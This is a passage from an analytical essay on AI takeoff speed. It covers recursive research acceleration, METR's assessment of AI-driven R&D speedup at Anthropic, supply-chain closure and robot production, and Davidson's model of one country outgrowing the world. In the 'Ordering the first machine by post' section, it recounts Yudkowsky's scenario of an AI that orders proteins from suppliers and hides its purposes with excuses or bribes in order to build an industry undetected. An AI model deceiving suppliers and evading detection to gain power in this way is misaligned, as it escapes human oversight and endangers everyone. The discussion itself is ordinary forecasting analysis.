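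*Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) described the AI 2027 scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed. Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and other members of the team expected it later. In July 2025 the team's median date for an AI that can replace the best programmers became a year and a half later. The team's December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three years later than the previous version had. Evidence from Anthropic in November 2026 suggests earlier dates.

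### When progress speeds itself up

In *New report*, a 2013 forum post introducing a paper on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky asked whether the process of an AI reinvesting its intelligence in becoming more intelligent would "die out or blow up". Economists have since made the question more precise for a company that has automated all its research but can't get more chips.

The company's *software efficiency* is the amount of useful AI work it gets from a given set of chips. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. More efficient software lets the company's AI do more research each month, but each doubling of total research takes twice as much research as the last.

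Suppose *r* is 2 and the company needs four months to double its total research. Software efficiency then doubles twice, and the same chips do four times as much research each month. The next doubling of the total needs twice as much research, so it takes two months, and the one after that takes one month.

If *r* is one half, software efficiency rises by only 41 percent in the first four months. The next doubling of research takes 5.7 months and the one after that takes eight, so progress slows. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes four months.

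If *r* stayed at 2, the doublings would add up to infinite progress after eight months, which is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall. A project could still get far ahead, perhaps even with *r* at or below 1. If the first doubling of efficiency takes one month, a thousandfold improvement takes about six months when *r* is 1.2, ten months when it is 1, and just over two years when it is 0.8.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper for the research organization Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that *r* is probably above 1. They relied mainly on histories of how much more efficient software became as people put more work into it. Epoch AI had estimated *r* at about 1.4 for image-recognition programs, but below 1 for a leading chess program.

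These histories are an imperfect guide because the researchers who improved image recognition also had more computing power every year. If some of their success came from the extra computing power, *r* would be lower for a company with a fixed number of chips. But better methods can make an AI more capable as well as letting it run on less computing power, which would raise *r*.

Davidson and Tom Houlden went on to estimate how large the acceleration might be, in another Forethought paper of 2025. They used three uncertain inputs:

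- The first AI able to automate all AI research makes software progress between 2 and 32 times faster.
- The value of *r* at that point is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reaches its limits.

They estimate about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten. A year of progress here means what the field had recently achieved in a year from better software and more computers combined.

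Both percentages assume that AI has already automated AI research completely. The inputs are partly guesses, and the answer depends heavily on the range chosen for *r*. If the probability is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, *r* has a 58 percent chance of being above 1.

### Experiments need chips

Much of AI research is testing ideas, and a test may occupy thousands of chips for days. A company that copies its AI researchers gets more ideas but no extra chips for testing them. The copies also run on chips that the company could have used for experiments.

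*AI 2027* assumes that adding AI programmers speeds up research much less than proportionally. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which together do as much as 50,000 of the best human programmers working thirty times faster. This makes progress in AI methods only four times faster.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily labour can replace chips. If it is above 1, a company can keep speeding up its research by adding labour alone, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits how fast the research can go. The table uses a standard formula and assumes, for illustration, that labour and chips start out equally important.

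| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | 36 times | None |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in a 2025 paper. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, including what each company paid for researchers and for computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. If the companies responded by shifting strongly towards computing, that suggests each can replace the other.

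When Whitfill and Wu counted all research computing alike, they got an elasticity of about 2.6. But the largest models grew enormously over the decade, so an experiment close to their size came to need far more computing. When they instead counted how many such experiments a company had enough computing to run, they got an elasticity of around zero. The top and bottom rows of the table therefore both fit the same data.

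The right way to count depends on whether researchers can learn what works in a large model by testing small ones. A small test would have underrated the transformer, but Gundlach and colleagues discovered this by training small models and extrapolating the trend to larger ones. A good researcher can sometimes predict results at large scale from small experiments, and an AI might become much better at this than people are.

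Davidson makes a similar reply to the chip objection. AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop the failures earlier. More efficient software also lets a company train a model of the same quality with fewer chips. These are good reasons to doubt that the elasticity is zero, but they don't show that it is above 1, and data from four companies over ten years is too limited to settle the question.

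### Whether research can run ahead of the economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that most of AI's value would come from doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. In their view, research and development accounts for a fairly small part of economic growth, and investment in machines and buildings matters more than people think. They also argued that a researcher's job needs many skills besides abstract reasoning. An AI that could do the whole job could probably do many other jobs too, so by then AI would already have spread widely.

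A lone project that used its AI only internally would miss out on revenue from ordinary jobs, which pays for the next generation of chips. It would also miss out on experience in those jobs, which supplies data that a laboratory doesn't have.

One reply is that AI companies don't need to automate the economy before they automate their own work. They have the best data on it, plenty of programming tasks with checkable answers, and a strong reason to begin there. Safe Superintelligence has shown that investors will pay for chips in advance. OpenBrain pays people to record the practical experience it lacks.

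Erdil and Barnett could answer that the company still depends on a large outside economy for investors' money and recorded tasks. Their claim about timing can be tested more directly. It would be hard to defend if AI greatly sped up AI research while most other jobs changed little.

### Faster coding and faster research

The best controlled evidence on programming comes from an early 2025 trial in which METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had saved them time. In a later report on a survey of AI users, METR (2026) notes that people in the trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points.

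METR repeated the trial with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR (2026) thinks the true effect is probably larger, because programmers had begun to leave out the tasks where they expected AI to help most, and the keenest AI users may not have taken part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, so this kind of trial is becoming less reliable.

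Coding is only part of research. If a researcher spends half the day on code and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even if the code took no time, the job would be just twice as fast.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this limit to argue that Anthropic's researchers may have sped up in other ways too. If the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, faster coding alone could increase the amount of code only so far, and a larger increase would mean that the other work had also become faster. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In the discussion, a commenter described another possibility, based on a team whose code output had risen much more than its success. The team now tests more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

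The newest tests show a similar gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on work relevant to AI research. The models kept improving at tasks whose answers a computer can check, but were weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing tests is part of METR's own research and requires judgment about what is worth measuring.

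*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the task lengths estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than those AI could handle in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times longer than at Google. The *AI 2027* forecasts were more than 110 times longer. Some gap is expected because real research is messier than a benchmark, but one this large is a strong reason not to treat METR's task lengths as a measure of how much research AI can do unaided. AI can still speed up research a good deal by doing many short tasks.

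### Inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI. They saw internal data and interviewed staff about fifteen times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results:

- On well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.
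- Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, though METR called this a guess.

The evidence is hard to judge from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The remaining benchmark figures have weaknesses. The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when every developer's models are included, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

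Some of the acceleration may also be confined to tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI had earlier found faster progress on three of four measures of AI ability, and those three mostly covered programming and mathematics.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. METR also found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. This is encouraging for people who think labour can replace chips, but it doesn't test a company whose supply of chips is fixed, because Anthropic was still adding computers, though not fast enough to explain the acceleration.

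If METR is right, AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If better methods and more computing each used to supply half of Anthropic's progress, and computing grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts this speedup at two to three times.

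Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so labour must rise by the square of the increase in speed. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much research labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra therefore guesses that the speed-up in labour is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

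The agreement is less impressive than it looks because Cotra's tenfold depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured well. If the elasticity were 0.5, and labour and chips were equally important, no amount of extra labour could triple the pace. If AI labour did triple it, chips were not yet a hard limit for Anthropic.

The twelvefold figure is self-reported, and such reports have misled before. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Wunan, a forum user, quotes an earlier round in which Anthropic's heaviest AI users reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three, though someone who replied in the thread didn't believe it.

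Anthropic's public estimates rose quickly during 2026. In August it published a document describing the speed-up from AI as substantial but still less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less definite, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. These figures mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

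People still choose the direction of Anthropic's research, and AI does a growing share of the work that follows. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

A lone project's prospects also depend on whether its competitors are speeding up in the same way. Anthropic said that it had removed information that could help other developers go faster, so it evidently believes it knows something they don't. But its competitors have comparable models and use them in their own research. If they are three to seven months behind and Anthropic works at twice its old speed, its lead equals six to fourteen months of progress at the old pace. That lead is larger than before, but far too small for Anthropic to outgrow the world. A doubling is also far less than the fiftyfold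 speedup that OpenBrain reaches.

### What forecasters expect

The assessment surprised many people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Mowshowitz reckons that Anthropic is several months ahead of the timetable in *AI 2027*. Cotra's arithmetic supports this, since OpenBrain doesn't triple its progress in methods until January 2027 in that timetable.

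Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data. If the trend holds, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that *r* is high enough and that no shortage of chips or good judgment slows progress.

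The figures Naam collected suggest slower progress. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict, so AI's performance in real work fell further behind the forecasts.

Todd's trend comes from Anthropic and Naam's from OpenAI, and they measure different things, so both could be accurate. An AI that still fails at most long tasks can take over a growing share of research if people break the work into short tasks. Such an AI could not run the research alone, though Todd's trend implies that AI will do so by the end of 2027.

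## Production without suppliers: the nanofactory and the robot factory

Even an AI that could run all of its developer's research would need chips and electricity, and today's developers buy most of both. To grow without trade, a project would have to manufacture goods as well as do research. How far it could do so depends on its *supply-chain closure*, the extent to which a production system makes its own inputs, including its machines. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 using nanotechnology as their example, and researchers now ask much the same question about robots.

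### The factory that needs no suppliers

In "Total Nano Domination", a post from November 2008, Yudkowsky asked why one group might use nanotechnology to pull far ahead of everyone else when no group had done so with computing. He thought the difference was the supply chain. Engelbart could improve his own software, but he needed a chip company for his hardware and a power company for his electricity. Matching their quality or price himself would have cost a fortune. As long as outsiders did that work, he couldn't improve it, so his gains in software couldn't compound through it.

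A factory that built things atom by atom might need no suppliers. Atoms of the same kind are interchangeable, so its surroundings would hold "an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts". It would have its own power if it could build solar cells, and if it could also copy itself, its owner would soon have two factories, then four, then eight. But Yudkowsky didn't think making everything in-house was enough. He doubted that Engelbart's group could have taken off even with its own chips and power station, because using computers to make better computers did not bring large enough gains.

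Yudkowsky also imagined sending machines back to 1950. Someone who received a modern computer probably couldn't use it to take over the world, because making more computers would require chip factories that didn't exist. A nanofactory with a library of designs for power generators and surveillance devices might be enough.

With closure, new ideas would also come into use much faster. Inventors often announce something like a battery that is 50 percent better, and then nobody hears of it again because it is too expensive or difficult to manufacture. If nanofactories could rebuild a country's weapons in five minutes, its rivals might treat the same announcement as a military emergency. Yudkowsky concluded that races become less stable as the participants make more of what they need themselves, even if they all start out equal.

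### Why a head start might not be enough

Yudkowsky spent much of the post on reasons a nanotechnology race might have no winner. He imagined a hundred groups, one of which builds a self-copying machine a week before the others. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, had calculated that some such machines could spread around the Earth in two days. But machines that can only copy themselves don't give their owner control of anything. The leading group would still need weapons or surveillance, and a week might be far too short to design them.

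Self-reproduction also comes in degrees. A machine may make 25, 50, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need "one last expensive computer chip". Yudkowsky therefore thought self-reproducing machines might not appear suddenly in one country while the others had nothing. By the time the first country's machines could copy themselves from whatever lay around them, other countries might have machines that copied themselves from prepared ingredients, and they would all still have their nuclear missiles.

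Design would remain difficult even after manufacturing became easy. Yudkowsky thought that *Nanosystems*, by Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the idea of nanofactories, made properly cautious assumptions except about debugging. Drexler assumed that any failure of a part would be immediate, visible and free of side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it takes millions of them around the world to make software work. The owner of a nanofactory might depend just as heavily on other people's designs.

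AI could remove that last protection. If the designers were software running on computers that the factory had built, the group would do both its production and its research in-house. Yudkowsky didn't really believe his detailed story, but he thought that any group in this position would be dangerous even with a very short lead.

### What the last one percent is worth

Suppose an automated factory makes 99 percent of its inputs by value and has to import the other 1 percent, perhaps a special chip. If outsiders can supply only $10 billion of that chip a year, the factory can produce at most about $1 trillion a year, however well it makes everything else. Maximum output equals the value of the available imports divided by the imported share.

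The table keeps the $10 billion limit and supposes that the factory starts by producing $1 billion a year and doubles its output annually.

| Share of inputs the factory must import | Ceiling on yearly output | Time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion | 4.3 years |
| 10% | $100 billion | 6.6 years |
| 1% | $1 trillion | 10 years |
| 0.1% | $10 trillion | 13.3 years |
| None | No ceiling from imports | Never |

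Cutting the imported share of inputs to a tenth of its previous level raises the ceiling on the factory's size tenfold, but a factory that doubles every year reaches the new ceiling in only about 3.3 more years. After that, it can grow only as fast as its suppliers. If they expand by 3 percent a year, so does the factory. Hanson thinks growth works roughly this way for everybody.

The owner could get around this by working out how to make the missing part in the factory, or by redesigning the products to use less of it. If the factory's imported share halved every year, its output could double every year on the same $10 billion of imports. Closure therefore has to keep rising, but it doesn't have to reach 100 percent. The owner could also pay the suppliers to expand, though a supplier that knows the factory can't run without its chip may charge much more for it.

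This arithmetic qualifies Yudkowsky's point about degrees. A country whose machines make 99 percent of themselves could grow about as fast for ten years as a country whose machines make everything, but after that only the second would keep doubling.

Human labour can be the missing input too. In a comment on one of Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky noted that automating one operation brings only a small gain while people still do many of the others, because the factory can't run at full speed until every operation is automated. He still expected automation to spread gradually, as it had in DNA sequencing, with operators looking after larger and larger systems until some systems needed no operators.

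### Automated plants that trade

Hanson agreed that automation would increase gradually, but he didn't think it would make production more local. Each group might automate a different stage and ship its parts to the others, so production could still involve many suppliers even if factories had no workers.

In "Whither Manufacturing?", posted in December 2008, Hanson explained why large central plants often beat small local ones. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output depends on the volume of its equipment, while its cost depends more on the surface area. A plant with eight times the volume has about four times the surface, so each unit costs roughly half as much to make. Small local plants save on transport, offer more variety and deliver sooner, so the better choice depends on the product. Hanson thought futurists had generalized too much from the personal computer, which beat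 the huge shared machines that people in the 1970s had expected. He also said that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve the quality they do, which makes their work hard to automate.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample was the general-purpose computer chip. Hanson had already explained in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* why such chips beat specialized ones. They were cheap because manufacturers made so many of them, and programming one was usually easier than designing a specialized chip. These savings outweighed the extra time and energy that general chips used. He thought general-purpose factories could win in the same way if they became cheap enough and saved enough on design and retooling.

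Drexler now emphasizes specialized machines. *Toward deep automation*, a post in his newsletter, considers a product that takes a thousand motions to make. A line of a thousand simple devices, each making one motion, can turn out as many products as a thousand general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces a thousand times as much per dollar. Drexler adds that factories working with atomic precision would also need this style of production.

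That favours Hanson, because a specialized line is worth building only for a product needed in huge numbers, and a plant that sells to the whole world can justify more such lines than one that supplies only itself. But Drexler also expects AI to make these lines much cheaper to design, which would help a project build its own.

In the most radical of Hanson's five scenarios, a local plant can copy itself in much less than a year. Hanson wrote that the first company or military power to build one could gain a large and sudden cost advantage. Its size would depend on what production had cost just before. Its suddenness would depend on how fast the plants copied themselves, how far behind rivals were, and whether anyone had designs ready for the plants to make. If rivals' plants already made 99 percent of themselves, production would be cheap for everyone, and the first plant to make all of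 itself would initially save its owner little.

### Ordering the first machine by post

The AI in Yudkowsky's 2011 scenario would use outside services, since it orders its first proteins by post. The supplier would fill this as an ordinary order, without knowing what the proteins were for.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had discussed a similar idea in 2008. Hanson pointed out that an AI will find it harder to build what it needs undetected if manufacturing is less local. Yudkowsky answered that a clever enough AI could cover nearly anything with an excuse or a bribe.

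The order is still a purchase, but the AI might need to make it only once. If so, outside supply would not limit the factory's growth, as it would if the factory had to keep importing 1 percent of its inputs.

The argument then depends on whether such a small purchase could start a complete industry. Hanson remarked that this assumes a great deal of intelligence, since a machine a week old, which had done nothing visible except order a few proteins, would have to know how to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Yudkowsky thought it possible because living cells already contain fairly general machinery that can reproduce itself. Cells show that very small factories can exist, but he did not explain how an AI would get from there to an industry.

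### How fast an automated economy could double

Robots are a less exotic way to produce without suppliers. Binder (2026) calculated in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an economy's output could double about once a year if AI and robots did all the work with present-day methods.

The calculation starts with US government tables for 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that record each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder replaced the workers with robots and computers, then used a method developed by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they made. Growth is slow today largely because there is no point in building factories that nobody can staff, and an economy that could manufacture its own workers would not have that problem.

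The robots are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of somebody paid $30 an hour does about $5,000 worth of work a week, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Steel, machinery and power stations take much longer.

The results vary with the assumptions. The first three rows below come from *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder's longer account of the method, and the last row comes from *The AI industrial explosion part 3*.

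| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Factories work their present hours | About 15 months |
| Factories work nearly around the clock | About 10½ months |
| Present hours, but robots and computing cost ten times as much | Just over 2 years |
| The economy reinvests only half of its output | About 20 months |
| Industry reorganizes to grow as fast as possible | 4 to 8 months |

Most of these figures leave out construction delays. Binder still gets a doubling time of well under two years with those delays included. The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, energy production takes about four years to double and then two more to double again.

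Binder cites similar estimates by Hanson in 2001 and by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought in 2025, both based on the assumption of full automation.

Binder's figures describe a whole national economy, so they don't show that one project could grow this fast alone. The calculation for the first few years also holds foreign trade at its present level. To double every year, a single company would have to build its own version of most of those 400 industries or buy from companies that were also expanding.

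Binder argues that even if people must still do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone displaced from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one. This is the same arithmetic as for closure, with people as the import. The argument works better for a country than for a company, which would have to compete with other employers for those workers. The workers would also need retraining, and a steelworker can't quickly become an electronics engineer.

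### How small a closed economy could be

*The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a forum post from January 2026, argues that a much smaller group of industries could grow almost by itself. Automated mines, metalworks and machine shops would supply one another and buy only a few things, such as semiconductors, from outside. These industries would not need more hospitals or housing, so slow progress there would not hold them back.

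A commenter replied that nearly every product depends, within a few steps, on steel, concrete, copper wire and many other staples. To separate from everyone else, the group would have to make almost all of these as cheaply as the rest of the world does, and by then it would be the size of a large country's economy. The post's author agreed that the group would be very large, but thought it would be far smaller than all of manufacturing, most of which makes consumer goods.

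Binder's results partly support the author, since heavy industry dominates the fastest-growing economy and consumer goods hardly matter. But nobody in the discussion worked out how small a closed group could be, and even the author's version would depend on buying chips.

Commenters on Binder's work disagreed about whether chip production would limit growth. One thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the hardest part. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* includes Binder's reply that chipmaking needs only a small share of the economy's equipment, so the economy could afford to spend much more on it. Binder conceded that a shortage within a broader category might not show up in the tables. The commenter doubted that more spending could quickly expand such a complicated industry.

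The commenter has the stronger argument about a lone project. Lacking an input that makes up only 1 percent of the total by value can still stop production of the other 99 percent. A project could use older kinds of chips, which are easier to make in quantity, but its AI would then run more slowly or use more power.

### Robots and their gears

For now, people build robots in ordinary factories. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how fast production had grown since 2022.

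| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figure for humanoids is the least reliable, because a very small number is easy to double. Denain and Rivière also found that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, since few of the machines could do much useful work. Binder notes that the best systems in 2026 could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, written by someone who has worked as a manufacturing engineer, says that car production still needs people to assemble bundles of flexible wires.

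If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, manufacturers would need new factories to meet the enormous demand. These take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Based on wartime production of tanks, aircraft and drones, Denain and Rivière think that output of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots could then double every 10 to 16 months. This is close to Binder's figure for a whole automated economy, but their estimate assumes people run the factories and robots don't yet build robots.

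A shortage of one part could limit how many humanoid robots can be built. Their joints need precision gears called reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million of one type a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so even if robot makers got every one, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras are far more plentiful, with 7 billion made each year.

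Suppliers could probably increase their output of reducers 10 to 30 times within a few years of a surge in demand, because these gears don't need the extreme precision of computer chips. Denain and Rivière therefore consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. Factories making 10 million a year would still employ between 40,000 and 120,000 people, or roughly one worker for every 80 to 250 robots made each year.

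### A chip plant in Texas

In 2026 Elon Musk's companies began the most ambitious current attempt to bring a supply chain in-house. Tesla buys chips from Samsung, TSMC and Micron, but Fortune (2026) reports that Musk thinks they can't meet all its needs. Tesla and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, are therefore building a plant called Terafab. Hong (2026), in *Everything's bigger in Texas*, describes plans to make processors and memory and package them under one roof, producing enough chips each year for computers that draw more than a terawatt. That would be about a thousand times what Colossus 2 draws.

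The plan follows Yudkowsky's reasoning about Engelbart. A company that makes its own chips can also improve them. According to the Chinese news report *曝马斯克 Terafab 晶圆厂拟向阿斯麦下达 400 亿美元订单* (吴, 2026), Terafab hopes to design a chip in a few weeks, instead of six to nine months, by doing every stage in one place.

But Terafab will have to buy the machines that make the chips. The Next Web's *Musk is asking chip suppliers to move at ‘light speed’* (2026) reports that Musk's teams asked three of the main equipment makers, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research, for prices and delivery dates. Terafab also needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. 凤凰网's *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026) reports that Terafab told ASML it might want as many as 100 of them by 2030, and that ASML delivered only 48 to all its customers in 2025. At about $400 million each, 100 machines would cost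 about $40 billion, more than twice the $16.8 billion budget for the plant's first phase.

Terafab will also need 3,000 workers in its first phase. It might eventually make a large part, by value, of what goes into its owners' computers, but it still couldn't expand faster than ASML was willing and able to supply it with lithography machines, because it can't make them itself.

ASML has left the order almost entirely out of its internal forecasts because it considers Musk's plan too aggressive. Musk wants to start trial production in mid-2027 and mass production in the third quarter of 2028, although experienced chipmakers usually need three to five years to build an advanced plant. The first ASML machine was due by the end of 2026 but will now arrive in early 2027 because Terafab's test line isn't ready for it. Tesla is negotiating for Intel to make its next generation of AI chips in case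 the plant is late.

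## A country or company outgrowing the world: Forethought's 2025 calculation

Terafab's owners will keep trading with an economy far larger than their own, however much of their supply chain they bring in-house. Tom Davidson, who had studied how far AI could speed up its own research, examined who could do without trade in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025). He considered whether the leading country in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone and, in an appendix, whether one company could. He called the paper speculative and said he held its conclusions lightly.

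### Why a lead can widen

If two economies grow at the same constant percentage rate, neither gains on the other. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grow by 3 percent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson thinks this would change once AI and robots could do all human work. An economy could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output. Its percentage growth rate would rise as it grew, which is called *superexponential growth*. Davidson (2021) argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world growth sped up in a similar way over the past 10,000 years, as higher output led to more people, more tools and better technology. Then people in richer countries began having fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for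 about 150 years. Machines that do people's work would restore the earlier feedback loop, since a richer economy can build more of them.

The 2025 paper uses a simple equation for this kind of growth:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Here *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output, *Y*(*t*) is its output after *t* years, and *k* sets the speed of growth. The growth rate is *k* times output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. The bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero as *t* approaches 1/(*kY*₀), and output goes to infinity. An economy that starts larger reaches that point sooner.

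Suppose two blocs neither trade nor share ideas. They start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, and the larger one grows by 3 percent a year at first. Its output would become infinite after 33.3 years.

| Time | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share | Larger bloc's yearly growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% |
| 16.7 years (half of the time to blow-up) | 120 | 60 | 67% | 6% |
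| 30 years (90%) | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |
| 33 years (99%) | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% |

Both blocs follow the same path, with the smaller one always 16.7 years behind. Because of this lag, the larger bloc is one and a half times the size of the smaller while growth is slow, and fifty times its size when output doubles every few months.

No real economy can reach infinite output, so the equation's blow-up is not a forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to 2,000 years of world population and found that it gave an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, though Time reported that von Foerster did not really believe it. Scientists in Vienna planned to spend that day at the Complexity Science Hub's *Doomsday Conference*, discussing the merits and flaws of such predictions. Population growth has slowed a great deal since 1960, so a curve that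 fits thousands of years of history can still fail within decades if people change their behaviour.

The equation may also exaggerate how fast a lead widens. In Davidson's equation, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a more general version to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, and his best estimate was that the growth rate rises by only about 46 percent. On that estimate, the larger bloc in the example would have 76 percent of world output after growing tenfold and 93 percent after growing a hundredfold, compared with 86 and 98 percent under Davidson's equation.

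Economists also have a standard reason to doubt that growth will be superexponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that in a widely used theory, new ideas become harder to find, so a fixed population could not keep technology improving even at a constant percentage rate. Davidson's argument works only if the number of AI researchers and robots grows fast enough to overcome this difficulty.

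### More than half of the world

Real countries trade, and countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country had the same AI and the United States stopped trading while the others kept trading, the rest of the world would be the larger bloc. By Davidson's equation, the American share of world output would fall from 25 percent to less than 5 percent by the time the others had grown tenfold.

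A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. With that much, it could do so without any trade. It could also keep trading but insist on terms that kept it ahead, because it would lose less than its partners if the talks failed. A country with a quarter of world output couldn't get such terms by threatening to stop trading.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8 percent. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 percent of world output. China, starting from about a fifth, would reach two thirds.

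The comparison with Britain only weakly supports this. Britain's rise took four centuries, more than half of them before the Industrial Revolution. Britain also traded throughout, and even when it had 8 percent of the world economy, it could trade with the other 92 percent. With a 73 percent share, the United States would have to find most of its customers and suppliers at home.

A group of allies could also pass the threshold together. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia produce about 50.5 percent of world output. Without Australia, they would fall below half. Their majority would also stay small until their economies had grown a great deal. By his equation, they would have 55 percent of world output after growing tenfold and 75 percent after growing a hundredfold.

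### The price of breaking away

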